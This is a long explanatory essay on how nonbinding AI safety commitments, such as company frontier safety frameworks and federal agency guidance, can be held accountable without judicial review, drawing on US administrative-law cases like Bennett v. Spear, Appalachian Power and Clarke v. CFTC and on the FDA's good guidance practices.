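# Holding Nonbinding AI Safety Commitments Accountable Without Judicial Review

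## What makes a safety commitment nonbinding, and what accountability requires

An AI safety commitment is a public statement of how AI developers will, or should, find and limit the harm their systems could do. Governments and companies have issued many of these commitments, most of which are not legally binding. A developer that ignores one usually breaks no statute, and outsiders usually cannot challenge it in court.

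Legal scholars call such norms soft law. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines them as instruments that set substantive expectations but cannot be directly enforced by government, and expects them to fill most of the gap while conventional regulation of AI arrives piecemeal. Tech Monitor reported that researchers at Arizona State University found 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period.

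### Three kinds of document

Some of these documents are government guidance. In 2019 the Australian government sought public comment on eight voluntary principles for designing and using AI. One of them, the subject of *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), called for "an efficient process" by which a person could challenge an algorithm's use or output. The principle is voluntary, so an applicant whose bank offers no such process cannot invoke it against the bank.

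Others are joint pledges, which companies often make at a government's request. The best known are the commitments that leading AI developers made to the White House in July 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that officials and executives negotiated them without public deliberation or a legislative vote.

A company may also write a document alone, such as a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, "voluntary" and "a living document". It describes the goals in the accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its own progress.

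### Why agencies and companies prefer documents that bind nobody

A US federal agency that wants to bind the public can adopt a legislative rule, which has the force of law, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. A guidance document does not require these steps. It explains how the agency interprets a statute or regulation, or how it plans to use its discretion, and it has no force of law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies can issue and revoke guidance faster than rules, with fewer resources and less public involvement.

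*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that the exemption applies only if guidance does not create a "binding norm" and leaves the agency's decision-makers free to exercise discretion. If a court finds that a guidance document is binding, it treats the document as a legislative rule that the agency adopted by the wrong procedure. Critics complain that agencies get the binding effect anyway, because a firm that depends on an agency's goodwill is unlikely to test whether the guidance is optional. The Congressional Research Service also describes a milder complaint, that regulated firms feel pressure even when the agency acts in good faith. It notes a reply from scholars whose empirical work suggests that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny.

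Companies have no rulemaking procedure to avoid, but nonbinding commitments let them avoid fixed obligations whose cost they cannot yet estimate, and the liability that might follow from breaking them. The wording of their frameworks shows this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to consider something. Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal duties, saying it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

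Regulated firms typically object to agency guidance because it binds them too much in practice. The typical objection to a company's framework is that it binds the company too little, and it comes from members of the public whom the company's systems might harm.

### What judicial review supplies

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government agency acted lawfully. It does not cover companies' promises, which are not agency action. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not provide for review of the President's actions either, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. Even for agencies, the APA generally allows review only of final agency action, meaning an act that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, which much agency guidance lacks.

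Where judicial review is available, it gives outsiders a right to complain, an explanation from the agency, a legal standard, and a remedy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). A person can sue if the agency caused them a concrete injury that a court could repair; an interest in good government that every citizen shares is not enough. The agency must provide the essential facts behind its decision and a satisfactory explanation of it, and the court judges the decision only on the grounds the agency gave. Among other grounds, the court must set aside action that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". It can annul what the agency did or order it to do what it unlawfully failed to do, but the Administrative Procedure Act provides no money damages.

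These powers are limited, because a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, but they can still stop a rule from taking effect. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule during litigation because the agency had probably failed to respond adequately to a particular public comment. A company faces no such risk if it fails to respond adequately to a comment on its safety framework.

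Courts can still play a role when a safety commitment is not subject to judicial review. Someone who requests an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if the agency withholds them. The judge decides whether the agency may withhold the records, not whether the policy in them is sound. For companies, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deception, meaning a misleading and material statement or omission. A developer that publishes a safety promise and misleads customers about keeping it may therefore have to answer in court for the misleading statement, even though no law required the promise.

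### Five questions to ask of any commitment

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, but it can also be a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Under this definition, a commitment with no legal force can therefore produce real accountability. Bovens does require the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. *Introduction*, a Cambridge chapter on an "interactionist view" of accountability, quotes a definition by Olsen that also requires someone to formulate and apply a standard for judging the conduct.

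Put together with the elements of judicial review, these definitions yield five questions for any nonbinding document:

- **Who can object?** The candidates include regulated firms, employees, customers and the public at large. Catastrophic risk is an awkward case, because it threatens everyone alike, and an injury that everyone shares is the kind that courts are least willing to hear about.
- **To whom?** There has to be an identifiable person or body with a duty to respond. Publication to the world at large does not create one.
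- **Against what standard?** The standard may be a statute, an outside norm or the author's own text. If it is the author's own text, the author may be able to change it.
- **On what evidence?** *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. An outsider may manage the former with a leaked memo or a public test result, while the proof needed for the latter often sits inside the company.
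- **With what consequence?** Fines and annulment count, and so does bad publicity. Bovens notes that the forum need not impose the consequence itself: an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a finding, but a parliament that reads it can put pressure on the minister.

Rost applied a similar test, also taken from Bovens, to six arrangements for governing AI. Rost rated the Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "strong" on accountability. The agency reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. Rost rated AI developers' voluntary commitments "failing", with none of Bovens's conditions met. These are one analyst's ratings, and the second is a little too harsh. Stelling and colleagues found that G42, an Emirati company, commits to annual external audits of compliance with its framework, and that Anthropic commits to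 roughly annual third-party reviews that cover only whether it followed its procedures. These outside reviewers are a forum of a sort, but neither commitment, as they describe it, gives an outsider any right to start a review.

### Contestability and transparency

The literature calls this missing right contestability. For safety commitments, it means that an outsider can challenge a document, or conduct under it, before someone who must answer and can change the result.

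The term "contestability" comes mainly from research on automated decisions about individuals, such as loans, hiring and sentencing, and writers use it in different ways. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines it as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Lyons and colleagues argue that people need not only an explanation but also a way to contest the decision and a process for reviewing it. This broader definition suits safety commitments better, because information is the part that companies already supply to some extent. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) also includes third parties among those who can bring a challenge, which matters when a document concerns risks to the public and there is no individual decision to appeal.

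Transparency makes contestability easier but cannot replace it. Bovens makes the same point about accountability, arguing that open government gives a forum facts but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, in which knowing what a platform had done to them did little to help users contest it. Some platforms had no review process for the content they removed. Of the 230 users who appealed, many got no instructions on how to begin, and some never received a reply.

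The risk reports Anthropic now publishes raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. They give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is more than most developers disclose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcomed this disclosure but noted that, under the version of the policy that introduced the reports, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. A reader who finds a flaw in a report can publish a criticism, but the company might not reply.

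### The case for leaving commitments loose, and the case against

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant makes a pragmatic case for soft law over binding rules. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, he calls it perhaps the worst form of governance apart from the others. Soft law can also become binding later. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019.

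The fullest defence of flexibility comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. The old version implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and the new one dropped this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid commitment helps only if its author predicted the future correctly. Otherwise, staff spend their time meeting the letter of a requirement that no longer serves safety. Karnofsky worries, for instance, that the old policy drew effort towards a few measures against the theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and away from ordinary security. The evidence about risk was also inconclusive. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that one risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling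 evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky adds that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. His argument is that companies will promise less if every promise is permanent. Williams and Freund argue that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They would rather see a developer admit its limits than retain a commitment it will not honour.

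Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending his own design, but he offers some evidence that a nonbinding text can change conduct. He says the policy led the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) than it otherwise would have.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another reader wrote that people had relied on the promise, even in choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The policy had always been open to revision, so in a formal sense nobody was cheated. But Williams and Freund, who largely accept the reasons for the change, say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. A revisable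 commitment can win nearly as much trust as a binding one, and the people who relied on it bear the loss when the terms change.

When commitments are loose, whether companies keep them also depends on self-interest. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) identifies reliance on aligned incentives as the most cited weakness of soft law. The record so far partly supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly, and notes that no standardised external audits of company frameworks exist.

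Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results give a rough idea of how much technical uncertainty explains the looseness of the commitments. On risk analysis, a company that copied the best practice of every peer would score only 39%, which fits the view that nobody yet knows how to write firm terms. On governance (who decides, who checks, who reports to the board), such a company would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Banking and aviation have had methods for that work for decades, and some AI developers have already adopted parts of them. The case for flexibility is therefore much stronger for danger thresholds than for audits and oversight. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in private.

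A developer can change its promises and still be accountable. US courts allow an agency to reverse its own policy if it gives a reasoned explanation, and under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its February revision, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. Unlike an agency, however, Anthropic answered to nobody outside the company with the power to demand those reasons, or to set the revision aside if they had been poor.

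## When US courts will review agency guidance

An agency has to defend its reasons to a judge only if a court agrees to hear the challenge. For guidance, that usually depends on whether the document counts as final agency action. The current test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued a biological opinion, an assessment of how a government project would affect endangered species. In effect, the opinion required minimum water levels in certain reservoirs to protect a species of fish. People who expected this to cost them money sued.

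The Court drew two conditions from its earlier decisions. The action must "mark the consummation of the agency's decisionmaking process", which rules out tentative or intermediate steps. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have other legal consequences. The biological opinion met both conditions because the Service had finished its work and the opinion changed the legal terms on which another agency could harm the fish.

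Guidance usually fails for lack of legal consequences, and the hard cases concern guidance that people feel they must follow anyway.

### Two EPA documents with opposite results

In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), power companies and industry groups challenged a 19-page guidance document on air-pollution permits. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, decided the case. State officials issue these permits, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block one by objecting within 45 days. The guidance told states to check whether existing standards made each plant monitor its emissions closely enough, and to put stricter terms in the permit if they did not.

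The EPA argued that the guidance was not binding, citing a closing paragraph that disclaimed any legal effect. The judges dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate that the agency had attached to all its guidance since 1991. They wrote that the rest "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree.

The court held that guidance can bind "as a practical matter" if officials in the field treat it as controlling, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if the agency leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. State officials were already using this guidance to demand continuous smoke monitors from plants whose existing standards called for inspection by eye. The court did not think the EPA's ability to revise the document later made it less binding, since even the Constitution can be amended. It held that the EPA had in effect rewritten one of its rules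 without rulemaking.

In 2014, the EPA won *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* in the D.C. Circuit, where West Virginia, Kentucky and the coal industry had challenged its 2011 guidance on water permits for surface coal mines. In the guidance, the agency advised its staff to ask state officials to consider whether a mine would raise the conductivity of nearby streams, a sign of dissolved salts that can endanger aquatic life. For Appalachia, it recommended levels no higher than 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimetre.

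The EPA conceded that it had finished deciding, so the remaining question was whether the guidance had legal consequences. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, concluded that it did not. The government's lawyer had told the judges that states were "free to ignore" the guidance. The EPA could not base an enforcement action on it or use it to defend denying a permit. The document contained disclaimers throughout and no relevant commands. The coal companies replied that applicants had no real choice, because the EPA could object to their permits. Kavanaugh accepted that applicants might feel pressure to conform, but he did not regard that pressure as an order. A company could sue if it was denied a permit.

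In both cases the EPA was steering state decisions that it had the power to block. The results differed because of how the agency had worded each document and how officials were applying it. An agency can therefore keep guidance out of court for a time by writing it as recommendations and treating it that way, but it must then justify each later decision as if the guidance did not exist.

### What the Supreme Court added in 2012 and 2016

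*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) began when the EPA decided that a couple's land contained waters protected by the Clean Water Act. It ordered them to restore the land according to an agency plan and to give its staff access to the site and their records. The Sacketts asked for a hearing, and the EPA refused. By the government's account, each day they waited could add $75,000 to their liability. The Supreme Court held that the order was final because it created a legal duty to restore the land and the agency offered no further review of its findings.

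*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, treats the Sacketts' order as guidance. This is a broad use of the term, because ordinary guidance does not carry penalties for disobedience.

In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) considered something closer to guidance. The Corps had formally determined that a company's land contained protected waters, but the determination did not order the company to do anything. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that if the Corps had found no protected waters, its internal rules would have kept the government from asserting jurisdiction over the land for five years. The determination denied the company this safe harbour, or protection from enforcement, and Roberts counted the denial as a legal consequence.

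He also called the Court's approach to finality "pragmatic" and cited a 1956 case about trucking permits. In that case, the Interstate Commerce Commission had announced that certain farm goods did not qualify for an exemption, and the Court let carriers challenge the announcement because they risked penalties if they ignored it.

Two concurring justices in *Hawkes* disagreed about what makes an agency action final. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* reports that Justice Elena Kagan thought the action must have a binding legal effect, while Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought an immediate practical effect was enough. The majority did not have to choose between these views because it found a legal consequence in *Hawkes*.

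### Letters from agency staff

Much of the advice companies receive comes from agency staff, and courts disagree about when a staff decision is complete. The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) concerned software that lets call-centre workers play recorded clips during a live call. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that the agency's robocall restrictions did not cover the software. Complaints followed, and staff learned that some workers were using the software to run several conversations at once. In 2016, the staff reversed their opinion and gave the industry six months to comply.

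The court dismissed the industry's challenge by two votes to one, without deciding whether the letter had legal consequences. The majority held that the letter was incomplete because it gave only the staff's view. FTC rules give a company some protection from enforcement if it relies in good faith on advice from the Commission itself, but none if it relies on staff advice. The trade association could also have asked the Commission for an opinion but had not. This reasoning would not apply to a policy adopted by the commissioners themselves, such as the FTC's 2026 proposed statement on AI accuracy if they approved it.

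Judge Patricia Millett, dissenting, thought the majority had mistaken the agency's formal structure for its practice. Staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, and the Commission had never reviewed any of them. Meanwhile, companies had to shut down a line of business or risk penalties. The Supreme Court declined to take the case (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

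The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite result in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023). PredictIt, a market where people trade on political events, had operated since 2014 under a no-action letter, in which agency staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient keeps to certain conditions. In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They accused the university behind the market of breaking the letter's terms, without saying which ones, and directed that all contracts close by the following February.

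The court treated the original no-action letter as a licence, since the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) defines that word to include any "form of permission". The withdrawal was complete because nobody could appeal it within the agency. It had legal consequences because, under the Commission's rules, the recipient "may rely" on a no-action letter. The court ordered a preliminary injunction, which protected the market while the case continued.

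Judge James Ho, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that he knew of no circuit that had previously treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final, Courthouse News reported. Judge James Graves dissented. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* criticises the majority's reading of the rule, which provides that "only" the recipient may rely on the letter and that the letter binds only the division that issued it. Those words are most naturally read as limiting who can rely on a letter, not as binding the Commission. The finding on legal consequences is therefore the decision's weak point. The finding that the staff had finished deciding is easier to defend, because PredictIt had no other recourse.

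*An Inch or a Mile* (2025) describes *Clarke* as a road map, in one jurisdiction, for companies that want to challenge informal guidance. The older framework persists elsewhere. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons* (2026), the federal trial court in Washington still quoted the *Bennett* test as it appears in *Hawkes*.

### Legal effect or practical effect

The lower courts have split roughly as Kagan and Ginsburg did. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* classifies the D.C. and Sixth Circuits as emphasizing legal effect, and the Fifth and Ninth as emphasizing practical effect.

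In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit refused to review an EPA memo that let major sources of toxic emissions move into a category with lighter limits once they had cut their emissions enough. The memo might well have led to dirtier air, but the court found that it had no direct legal consequence. The court did not read *Hawkes* as inviting "some sort of common-sense approach". The Sixth Circuit has likewise held that a harm does not count if it results from the independent choices of third parties.

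The Fifth Circuit asks whether guidance makes a party choose between changing its conduct and risking liability. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), it reviewed federal guidance on when refusing to hire people with criminal records is unlawful discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) admitted that the guidance bound its own staff, and employers that ignored it risked liability. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a standard for sharing reports of suspected terrorism, partly because an agency that departed from the standard could lose its place in the information-sharing programme.

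Commentators disagree about how wide the gap is. Parsons (2020), in *The Substantial Impact Approach*, reads *California Communities* as a step towards flexibility, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that an action can be final without being binding. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* reads the same decision as a return to formalism. Both readings are partly right, because the court allowed for review of some nonbinding documents but required a legal consequence that few of them have. The court itself wrote that the nature of agency action is "too often in the eye of the beholder".

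The split has limited importance for AI safety because even the Fifth Circuit's test suits a regulated company, which can show that it must change its conduct or risk a penalty. Someone who fears that federal guidance is too lenient towards AI developers is in the same position as the Californians who objected to the EPA memo. They object to what a company may do next, and they face no court order or penalty themselves.

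### Other barriers to review

A challenge to final guidance can still fail for other reasons, including ripeness, the rule that a dispute must have developed far enough for a court to decide it. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts sometimes refuse to hear a challenge to a policy statement until the agency has applied it to someone. Judges developed the ripeness doctrine and have some latitude in applying it, whereas Congress wrote the finality requirement into the APA. In *Appalachian Power*, the EPA argued that the court should wait for a dispute over a particular permit. The judges disagreed because the EPA's power to issue those instructions did not depend on the details of any one permit.

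As in any suit against an agency, the plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury. The plaintiff need not be the recipient of the agency's letter. In *Clarke*, the plaintiffs were traders, academics and market operators, and the university that held the letter did not join them.

Finally, the APA excludes from judicial review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that this covers a decision not to enforce a law, since agencies have limited staff and must set priorities. Courts will therefore rarely compel an agency to pursue a particular AI developer at a citizen's request. The Fifth Circuit refused to apply this presumption to the PredictIt letter because the staff had withdrawn a permission.

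### Presidents and private companies

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts cannot review presidential acts under the APA. Massachusetts had challenged the census figures used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Secretary of Commerce reports the figures to the President, who sends the result to Congress. The Court held that the Secretary's report was not final because the President could still change the outcome. The President's own step was not reviewable under the APA either, because the Act does not mention the President and, out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court would not treat that silence as permission for review.

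If an agency only advises and the President decides, neither step can be challenged under the APA. Review may become possible once an agency carries out the President's decision. Parsons cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order after an agency had issued final rules to implement it. The order barred federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers.

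A company's promise is even less open to judicial review than agency guidance. The APA defines agency action as an agency's rule, order, licence, sanction or relief, or its failure to act, and a developer's safety framework is none of these. The government's response to a framework could be agency action, however. If agency staff wrote to a developer that they would not recommend enforcement while it kept to its framework, withdrawing that letter might be final agency action in the Fifth Circuit. Even then, the court would review the agency's reasons for withdrawing the letter and would not order the company to keep its promise.

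### A hypothetical: the federal testing guide

A federal agency might publish a guide saying that before releasing any new AI model, developers "should" test its ability to help carry out cyberattacks, even though no statute requires the test.

The guide is probably complete if the head of the agency signs it as settled policy. The D.C. Circuit would probably call it incomplete if staff sign it, disclaim any authority to speak for the agency, and leave developers free to ask the agency's leaders for a ruling.

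The guide does not meet the legal-consequences requirement in either case. A developer that skips the test breaks no law and loses no permit, much as states were free to ignore the EPA's mining guidance. The Fifth Circuit would probably agree, despite its broader test. In *Texas v. EEOC*, an employer that ignored the guidance risked liability under an anti-discrimination statute, whereas no statute backs this guide. The answer could change if the agency promised not to enforce some existing law against developers who ran the test, because that would create a safe harbour like the one in *Hawkes*.

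Now suppose the agency makes the test a condition of federal purchasing by instructing government buyers to reject any model whose developer has not run it. The instruction is complete once it takes effect, provided that the agency has authority to issue it. It also has consequences, since buyers must follow it and a developer that skips the test can no longer sell to them. The guidance in *Appalachian Power* was similar in that state officials had to apply it to every permit. Even a court in Washington would probably find the instruction final.

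The comparison is imperfect because the government is acting here as a customer rather than issuing a permit. The APA also allows review only where a plaintiff has "no other adequate remedy in a court". Losing bidders have separate procedures for challenging federal contract decisions, and a judge might require the developer to use them. If the President imposed the condition by executive order, the developer would have to wait for an agency to implement it.

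Making the test a condition of purchase lets developers that want federal business challenge it in court. It does little to help a member of the public who thinks the test is too easy, because that person would struggle to show either a legal consequence or a concrete injury.

### Should courts review more guidance?

Those who want more review object mainly to the requirement that an agency action have legal consequences before courts can review it. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, points out that this requirement overlaps with the test for whether a document is really a legislative rule. A document that qualifies as guidance therefore seems unreviewable until the agency enforces something, even if its policy is unlawful. In a brief in *Hawkes*, the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, asked the Supreme Court to drop the requirement,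 but the Court kept it.

Parsons would ask instead whether the guidance has a substantial impact on people outside the agency. Courts once used that question to decide whether guidance needed public comment, but later stopped. Parsons's main example is the 2017 memo that ended a programme shielding people who had entered the United States as children from deportation. Dulce Garcia, a San Diego lawyer who had arrived at age four, was among those who sued. Under a strict reading of finality, Garcia might have had to wait for deportation proceedings to begin. The government had not raised finality in the trial court, so the point was likely to go undecided. Of these proposals, Parsons's offers the most to the public because it looks beyond the liability of regulated companies, though a plaintiff worried about AI risk would still need standing.

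The case for restraint rests on how agencies might respond to review. The majority in *Soundboard* warned that if companies could challenge staff letters directly in court, staff might give less advice and give it more slowly, while judges would have to rule on thin records. The majority cited no data for this, but a company that depends on quick answers has reason to take it seriously. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* accepts that courts should review some guidance, but would exempt no-action letters because they resemble a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar trade-off in proposals to require more procedure before agencies issue policy statements, since the public might then learn less about what agencies intend.

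Review could also depend partly on whether the agency offers its own way to contest guidance. The cases already point in this direction. The Sacketts had asked for a hearing and could not get one. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* notes that the lack of any internal appeal helped make the staff's decision reviewable in *Clarke*. In *Soundboard*, the majority counted the trade association's failure to go to the Commission against it.

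It is hard to decide what counts as a way to contest guidance. Millett objected that the FTC had no duty to answer the association, and compared the association's position to "knocking on a door that will not open". Millett also noted that under the APA, an otherwise final action stays final even if an appeal within the agency is available, unless the agency's rules suspend the action during the appeal. A right to petition an agency about its guidance would therefore be a weak reason to deny judicial review if the agency could ignore the petition or apply the guidance in the meantime.

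In *Appalachian Power*, the D.C. Circuit observed that an agency's refusal of a petition for rulemaking may be final even though it orders nobody to do anything. If courts treated petitions about guidance the same way, an outsider who could not challenge the guidance in court might be able to challenge the agency's answer to a petition about it.

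## Federal reforms that let people challenge guidance inside the agency

A right to petition an agency about its guidance helps little unless the agency has to answer. Since 1997, federal reforms have tried to let people challenge guidance inside the agency, without a lawsuit. Most responded to regulated firms' complaints that guidance was binding them in practice. The best evidence on that complaint comes from a set of interviews.

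### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, a study by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, examines how officials and firms treat guidance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure, supported the research. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About a quarter were career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and a fifth came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked at one. Parrillo started with ACUS's contacts, asked each person who else knew the subject, and followed these referrals furthest for the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

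The interviews point to four pressures. The strongest arises when a firm needs the agency's approval before it can sell something. A former senior FDA official said that to get a drug approved, a company should "first, find out what FDA wants" and then do it without arguing. A company that ignores guidance may spend $100 million on a study that the agency rejects. Delay can hurt as much as refusal. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and they can lose the market to a competitor if they have to wait a year. A pulp mill renewing its air permit can resist the agency more, because the old permit stays in force until the EPA decides.

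Firms under constant inspection expect to break some rule eventually, so they follow guidance to build up goodwill with the regulator. Many also employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. A firm may also fear an enforcement case that would be expensive even if the firm won.

These pressures are weak in some fields, including, according to Parrillo, the FTC's consumer protection work. They are probably weak for most federal guidance on AI safety too, since no federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

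An agency could relieve the pressure by letting firms depart from guidance when they have a good reason. Officials often resist because competitors complain about special treatment, other firms ask for the same exception, and journalists or members of Congress suspect favouritism. Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency publishes its reasons for each exception and applies the exception to similar cases. This takes staff time, and requests pile up if a senior official has to approve each one. Firms also hesitate to appeal to the superior of an official who will handle their next application. Officials sometimes refuse simply because they think the guidance is right. Parrillo finds this the most troubling reason, because an agency that is unwilling to reconsider a policy ought to adopt it as a legislative rule.

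Parrillo concludes that agencies seldom set out to coerce anyone, whereas the law professor Robert Anthony, in an influential 1992 article, suspected that agencies often intended their guidance to bind.

Parrillo found interviewees by referral rather than at random, so the study cannot estimate how often firms follow guidance against their own judgement or how often agencies grant exceptions. The finding about good faith also rests partly on officials' accounts of their own motives. The finding about pressure is better supported, because former FDA officials, industry lawyers and a consumer group that monitors the FDA all described it.

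Parrillo also considers guidance that favours regulated firms, such as a statement that the agency will give some violation a low priority. The people the regulation protects could ask the agency to be stricter in a particular case, but they are rarely present when the agency decides cases. Parrillo therefore suggests that agencies seek their views while writing the guidance. That advice fits AI safety, where the people at risk from lenient guidance have no case of their own before the agency.

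### The FDA's good guidance practices

The FDA has the longest-running procedure of this kind. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (Zinberg, 2024) traces it to a petition from a council of medical-device makers in Indiana. The agency responded in February 1997 with a document on how it would develop and use guidance. Congress put parts of that document into law the same year and ordered the agency to write a regulation, which took effect in October 2000 (FDA, 2000).

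The FDA's regulation *Good guidance practices* (2019) sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers new interpretations of the law, policy changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues and highly controversial subjects. For these, the agency announces a draft in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), posts it online, invites comments and reviews them before publishing a final version. It may put the guidance into effect first and take comments later if it decides that prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate". Level 2 guidance covers existing practices and minor changes, and normally takes effect at once.

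Affected parties outside the FDA can suggest at any time that the agency revise or withdraw a guidance document, and they should explain why. The regulation does not require the FDA to reply.

Someone who believes that an FDA employee ignored these procedures or treated guidance as binding can also complain to the employee's supervisor, then to the next supervisor up. An ombudsman in the same part of the agency can help, and if that fails, the complainant can turn to the agency's chief mediator and ombudsman. The regulation does not give either ombudsman power to overrule the staff.

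FDA employees may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification" and a supervisor's agreement. *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020), a submission to ACUS, reports that staff take this requirement seriously and that lawyers use it to force a review of decisions that deviate from guidance. The requirement protects companies that followed the guidance. It also adds a layer of approval for companies that want an exception, one of the obstacles Parrillo's interviewees described.

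The procedure has not stopped the FDA from issuing guidance. Zinberg counts more than 190 draft and final documents in fiscal year 2023. But Zinberg also cites an analysis by the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who found that the average wait between draft and final guidance grew from under 20 months in 2011 to over 60.

A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking product approval almost always follow draft guidance, even though a draft is supposed to be a basis for comment and not yet the agency's position. An industry can therefore follow a draft for five years before the agency settles the objections to it.

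### The 2007 bulletin and the ACUS recommendations

In January 2007, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked executive agencies to adopt similar practices. Its *Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* applied to "significant" guidance, which included anything likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Senior officials had to approve such guidance, and staff had to label it as guidance and avoid words like "must". Agencies had to list it online and accept comments, but they had to publish a draft and respond to comments only for a narrower class of "economically significant" documents. The bulletin also let the public ask agencies to create, reconsider, modify or rescind guidance.

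According to Zinberg, most agencies were unenthusiastic. President Barack Obama revoked a companion executive order in 2009. In 2015, congressional auditors examined four departments and found that Education and Agriculture had written procedures for approving significant guidance, while Labor and Health and Human Services (HHS) did not. The bulletin has nevertheless lasted, and HHS's *Guidance Documents* web page, which the department last reviewed in January 2026, still presents it as the basis for the department's practice.

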